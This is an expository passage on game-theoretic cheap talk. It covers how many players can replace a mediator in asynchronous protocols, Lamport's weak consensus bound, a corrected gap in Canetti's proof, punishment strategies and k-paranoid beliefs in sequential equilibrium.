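Geffner and Halpern also sketch a game that enforces ordinary security, but only for strongly robust equilibria without strangers. It lets coalitions of any size up to k guess, and a correct guess greatly lowers everyone else's payoff. If a coalition member reveals their input while posing as honest, a correct guess by their partners therefore lowers that member's payoff too. A general reduction from ordinary secure computation was still an open problem in their 2023 paper.

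### Smaller numbers of players

For n ≤ 3(k+t), Geffner and Halpern use a problem called weak consensus. Each agent starts with a bit, and all honest agents must output the same bit. If everyone is honest and starts with the same bit, they must output that bit. If anyone cheats, the honest agents may agree on either value.

Lamport proved in *The Weak Byzantine Generals Problem* (1983) that this is impossible if a third or more of the agents may cheat. With three agents and one cheater, he constructs a chain of runs in which the honest agents must output 0 at one end and 1 at the other. Any two neighboring runs look the same to an agent who is honest in both, and the two honest agents in each run must agree, so the output must be the same at both ends, which is a contradiction.

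Geffner and Halpern connect this to mediators with a game in which each player chooses a bit and a label, "good" or "rational". The mediator sends everyone the first bit it receives, and everyone plays that bit with the label "good". Everyone gets 0 unless more than k+t players label themselves rational, or exactly k+t do and two of the others choose different bits. In either case, everyone gets 1 if k > 0 and −1 if k = 0.

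Suppose that, without the mediator, up to k+t deviators could make two honest players choose different bits. If there are fewer than k+t deviators, they can recruit others who behave honestly until the last moment, and then all k+t label themselves rational. This either lets the rational deviators gain or, if there are only strangers, harms the honest players. A robust replacement for the mediator must therefore achieve weak consensus despite k+t deviators, which Lamport showed is impossible when n ≤ 3(k+t). The theorem requires n > k+t+1 because the argument needs at least two players outside the coalition who could disagree.

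Lamport's proof works even if agents can detect missing messages, so this case doesn't depend on delays. It also proves the result for n = 3(k+t). Geffner and Halpern apply the majority argument there too, but it has a problem. If all the honest agents hold 0 and the cheaters claim to hold 1, the scheduler can exclude enough honest inputs to create a tie. The answer 1 is then permissible, so the attack produces no contradiction.

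### A gap in an earlier proof

Researchers had long accepted that asynchronous secure computation needs more than four parties per cheater. Canetti (1995) sketched a proof with four parties in *Studies in Secure Multiparty Computation and Applications*. One party cheats, another is delayed, and the other two want to know whether both their inputs are 1. Canetti argued that the conversation between these two can't depend on their inputs. The cheater would then have a small chance of making one of them output 0 and the other 1 by sending random messages.

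Geffner and Halpern found two problems with the original proof. First, the conversation can depend on the inputs through the output, for instance if the parties compare their answers at the end. Second, even if the cheater could fool either party separately, the messages needed to fool one might be incompatible with those needed to fool the other. If the parties finish by running a consensus protocol, they can never end up with different answers. Geffner and Halpern avoid both problems by making the two parties give the same wrong answer and using the chain of runs to show that the two deceptions are compatible. Canetti agreed that the original proof had a nontrivial problem and needed a different technique.

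The bound itself was not in doubt, because Abraham, Dolev and Stern had already rigorously proved a closely related bound for secret sharing, which a 1994 paper had supported with only a proof sketch. Their paper, *Revisiting Asynchronous Fault Tolerant Computation with Optimal Resilience* (2020), shows that if n ≤ 4t, no protocol that finishes with probability 1 can guarantee recovery of a one-bit secret with a probability that exceeds 1/2, the odds of a coin toss, by any fixed margin. In that case, even a protocol that is allowed some errors must still have some chance of never finishing.

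## Can threats reduce the number of players, and is the equilibrium credible?

In some games, fewer players than usual can replace a mediator if they threaten to punish anyone who stops the talk. Abraham and colleagues prove two theorems of this kind. Both require an *m-punishment strategy*, which leaves up to m deviators worse off than in the equilibrium. With a (k+t)-punishment strategy, more than 3k+4t players can replace the mediator exactly. With a (2k+2t)-punishment strategy, more than 2k+3t players can replace it with an error of ε.

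| | Players needed | One rational deviator | One rational deviator and one stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, no punishment | n > 4k+4t | 5 | 9 |
| Exact, with punishment | n > 3k+4t | 4 | 8 |
| Error ε, no punishment | n > 3k+3t | 4 | 7 |
| Error ε, with punishment | n > 2k+3t | 3 | 6 |

The honest players write the punishment into their wills. If a coalition stops sending messages and the honest players wait forever, the wills take effect and leave the coalition worse off. Default moves work equally well if they are a punishment, but otherwise the threat doesn't seem to help. As in the synchronous setting, the designer must know the rational players' payoffs.

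### Why everyone must finish or nobody

Without a threat, the talk has to finish even if all k+t deviators go silent. A threat gives rational players a reason to keep talking, so the talk only has to finish when up to t strangers go silent. It must still finish in that case, because otherwise the strangers could trigger the punishment and hurt the honest players.

A punishment may fail if some honest players have already acted on the mediator's advice, leaving only the rest to carry it out. In the exact protocol, a player who is ready to act therefore broadcasts "OK" and waits until 3(k+t)+1 players have done the same before acting. At least 2(k+t)+1 of those players are honest, and the underlying protocol guarantees that once this many honest players are ready, all the other honest players eventually will be. So either all the honest players finish or none do.

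This step also explains the bound. If t strangers stay silent, the other n−t players must supply the 3(k+t)+1 messages, which requires n > 3k+4t. If k rational players might also stay silent, the remaining n−k−t players would have to supply them, and the bound would again be n > 4k+4t.

The broadcasts need more than 3(k+t) players, so the approximate version can't always use them. In that version, up to k+t honest players may finish while the others wait forever. The players still waiting must be able to punish without the help of those who finished, so the second theorem requires a (2k+2t)-punishment strategy. This condition is demanding because, with three players and one possible deviator, any single player must be able to leave both of the others worse off.

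### A coalition that prefers the punishment

Even when all the honest players carry out the punishment, it may not deter a coalition that learns enough during the talk to know it is about to do badly. A punishment only has to be worse than the equilibrium on average, so such a coalition might prefer the punishment.

Abraham and colleagues give an example, which is easiest to follow with seven players and coalitions of up to two. Each player chooses 0, 1 or "quit", and everyone gets the same payoff:

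| Choices | Payoff |
|---|---|
| At least three players quit | 1.1 |
| At most two quit, and all the others choose 0 | 1 |
| At most two quit, and all the others choose 1 | 2 |
| Anything else | 0 |

The mediator tosses two fair coins to get bits a and b. It sends player i the value a + bi modulo 2, then tells everyone to play b. If everyone obeys, each player gets 1 or 2 with equal probability, for an average of 1.5. Quitting is a punishment strategy, because if five players quit, everyone gets only 1.1.

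A single player learns nothing about b from the first message. But odd-numbered players receive a + b and even-numbered players receive a, so players 1 and 2 can work out b by comparing messages. With a real mediator this doesn't help them, because the other five will play b anyway. With cheap talk, however, they can stop sending messages if b is 0, so that the wills take effect and they get 1.1 instead of 1. If b is 1, they carry on and get 2. Their average payoff rises to (2 + 1.1)/2 = 1.55.

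A harsher punishment would solve the problem in this game. If the five honest players left wills to choose 0 or 1 at random, the coalition could do no better than to quit. It would then get 1 if all five chose 0 and 2 if all five chose 1, each with probability 1/32, for an average of 3/32. But the theorem must hold for any punishment strategy, including the mild one.

### A mediator that reveals only the action

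Abraham and colleagues give a general remedy, which is to replace the original mediator with a *minimally informative* one that collects the players' inputs, simulates the original conversation privately and sends each player only the action to play. In the example, the players would learn nothing about b until the end. Until then, a coalition would expect 1.5 from continuing and 1.1 from stalling, so the threat would deter stalling.

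In this game the recommended action is b itself, so the remedy fails if a coalition can receive its advice and then prevent the honest players from receiving theirs. The proof models stalling with an imaginary scheduler that can lose messages to and from the mediator. In the June 2018 version, Abraham and colleagues require this scheduler to deliver all or none of the messages that the mediator sends at once. The October 2019 version omits this condition from the definition, but the proof still refers to "our constraints" on such schedulers and seems to need the condition.

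The new mediator must also be able to produce every outcome distribution that the old one could under some scheduler. In the 2019 version, it does this by counting its own turns. If it has all the inputs by its seventh turn, for example, it simulates the seventh scheduler on a fixed list, so a real scheduler can select any entry by delaying the inputs. The list can include every distribution only if the players and the mediator toss a limited number of coins, which the theorems assume. If some inputs are missing but at least n−k−t have arrived, the mediator goes ahead with those and simulates a fixed scheduler. A coalition may be able to influence which scheduler the mediator simulates, but it can't gain from this, because a robust equilibrium gives the same expected payoffs under every scheduler.

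Full implementation can make the talk extremely long. In the 2018 version, the mediator exchanges many numbered messages with each player and uses their order of arrival to choose a scheduler. The number of messages is exponential, but the paper gives inconsistent figures. One theorem has a bound proportional to 2ᴺ, where N is the number of messages in the original mediator game, while the exponent in a lemma grows like N log N. The 2019 version gives no bound for full implementation. The new mediator counts idle turns, which the message bound for responsive mediators doesn't cover.

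Weak implementation takes far fewer messages, because the mediator can always simulate the same scheduler. The number of messages is polynomial in n and linear in the size of the mediator's circuit. It doesn't depend on ε, whereas in a contract-signing protocol that Even, Goldreich and Lempel published in 1985, the expected number of messages grows in proportion to 1/ε.

Both theorems require the original strategies to be in *canonical form*, meaning that the mediator sends each player a limited number of messages, the last of which is "STOP", and the player then acts and halts. In some mediator games, a player who has already acted may still need to answer messages so that others can act, and may never know that the conversation is over. Abraham and colleagues conjecture, but did not prove, that a robust equilibrium can always be converted to canonical form.

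They also left open whether these are the smallest possible numbers of players. Geffner and Halpern's later impossibility theorem doesn't determine how many are necessary when a punishment is available. For example, the exact theorem requires four players when there is one rational deviator, but it doesn't rule out that three are enough.

### Would players continue after a deviation?

The equilibria so far guarantee that nobody gains by being the first to deviate, but not that the others would still want to follow the protocol after a deviation. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* illustrates the problem with a player who threatens to destroy the world unless another player hands over a dollar. Paying is part of a Nash equilibrium because the threat is never carried out. But if the other player refused, carrying it out would make no sense.

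*Sequential equilibrium*, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982, excludes threats like this. It consists of strategies and beliefs about what has happened so far. Each player's strategy must be optimal given their beliefs in every situation, including those that arise only after someone has deviated. The beliefs must also be consistent with the strategies. This means that there is some way to assign a small positive probability to every possible mistake so that, as these probabilities shrink to zero, the beliefs calculated by Bayes' rule converge to the players' beliefs. The k-resilient version applies the same requirements to coalitions of up to k players, who pool what they have seen.

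Geffner and Halpern prove that more than 3k players can replace a mediator in any k-resilient sequential equilibrium with a clock, and more than 4k can without one. For k = 1 with a clock, four players are enough, whereas Dino Gerardi's 2004 result needed five. The bounds are the same as for Nash equilibrium, so making the equilibrium credible requires no additional players, and the bounds can't be lowered.

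The theorems assume there are no strangers (t = 0). They also cover only equilibria whose probabilities are rational numbers, because the players must draw outcomes using messages of finite length. If all the probabilities are multiples of 1/N, the players can draw the outcome the same way they toss the mediator's coins, but with numbers modulo N instead of bits. If players could send arbitrary real numbers, the result would extend to mixtures of rational equilibria with any weights.

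In games without private types, the theorem with a clock implies that players can achieve exactly the k-resilient correlated equilibria by talking. Without a clock, where the outcome can depend on the scheduler, Geffner and Halpern show that a protocol can produce any given set of these equilibria, provided that each player expects the same payoff from every equilibrium in the set. They doubt that the achievable outcomes can be described as simply in games with private types, because a mediator can't tell whether a player is withholding their type or the message is late.

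### Believing that nobody else was deceived

A game for four players shows why the original protocol needs suitable beliefs. Each player picks a number from 1 to 4. Everyone gets 0 if the players pick at least three different numbers, and 1 otherwise. The mediator assigns each player a different number at random. Following the assignments is an equilibrium, because a player who copies someone else's number still leaves three different numbers.

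Now suppose the players replace the mediator with talk, and player 1 receives messages that contradict one another. Somebody has deviated, and player 1 may suspect that two of the others will now pick the same number. If so, copying one of the others could leave only two different numbers and raise everyone's payoff to 1. Copying doesn't lower player 1's payoff if the suspicion is wrong, so player 1 no longer wants to follow the protocol.

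Geffner and Halpern solve this with what they call *k-paranoid* beliefs. Whatever a coalition of up to k players has seen, it believes that the other players have lied only to its members and have been truthful among themselves. It also believes the lies were random messages that reveal nothing about the senders. Since the protocol works without the coalition's help, the coalition concludes that the others will still finish correctly. Player 1 then expects the other three to pick different numbers and has nothing to gain by copying one.

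These beliefs are consistent only if some pattern of small mistakes produces them. Giving every lie the same small probability doesn't work. If a player receives four strange messages, a single earlier lie to somebody else might have caused all four, and one lie would be more likely than four. Geffner and Halpern therefore make early lies far rarer than late ones. In round r, a player replaces each message with a random one with probability δ raised to the power 1/(2n)ʳ, and δ then shrinks to zero. With four players, the probability is δ^(1/8) in the first round and δ^(1/64) in the second. One first-round lie is then as likely as eight second-round lies, so a player who receives four strange messages in the second round believes that four separate lies caused them.

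The proof contains a small mistake. It assumes that at most n lies can occur in a round, but each of the n players can lie to n−1 others, so there can be n(n−1). With four players, all twelve second-round messages could be lies, which has probability δ^(12/64). A single first-round lie has the higher probability δ^(8/64), so it would be the more likely explanation. Replacing 2n with 2n² in the formula solves the problem, because one early lie is then less likely than any combination of later ones.

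The improvement on Gerardi's result doesn't depend on this repair. The proof explains what a coalition has seen without any lies among the other players. It adds only lies from those players to the coalition, at most k(n−k) per round. The original formula works whenever k(n−k) is less than 2n−1, which is always true for coalitions of one or two players.

For the version without a clock, Geffner and Halpern change the protocol so that players who have lied send the correct messages before they finish. A player who is stuck can then still expect to receive their advice eventually. Geffner and Halpern only outline the argument about beliefs. They add a scheduler that gives every possible order of events a positive probability and appeal to the same reasoning, but they don't say what replaces the round number when there are no rounds.

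Sequential equilibrium requires only that some consistent beliefs support the strategies, so paranoid beliefs are permissible even when they aren't the most natural ones. A player who receives four strange messages that one earlier lie would explain might well conclude that there was only one lie, and might then want to deviate. The theorem therefore shows that continuing can be rational after a deviation, but not that real players would hold the beliefs that make it rational.

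### Credible punishments

Wills alone don't make a punishment credible, because each player chooses what to write in their own will and the punishment may hurt the punishers too. One solution is a punishment that is itself an equilibrium. Geffner and Halpern define a *k-punishment equilibrium* as a k-resilient equilibrium of the underlying game that gives every player less than the outcome it is meant to protect. If the players expect one another to carry it out, no coalition of up to k players can gain by refusing. Geffner and Halpern use it to deal with players who withhold their types. If a player never reports a type, the mediator never replies, and the players carry out the punishment through their wills.

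They apply this only to games that still have a mediator. Their paper left open whether a punishment would let fewer players replace the mediator in a sequential equilibrium, as it does in a Nash equilibrium. Elchanan Ben-Porath claimed in 2003 that, with a punishment and a clock, three players were enough for a sequential equilibrium. The proof contained a serious error, and the 2008 results of Abraham and colleagues rule out a fixed limit on the number of rounds in general. Ben-Porath's corrected proof covers four or more players, and Geffner and Halpern have since shown that four players don't need a punishment.
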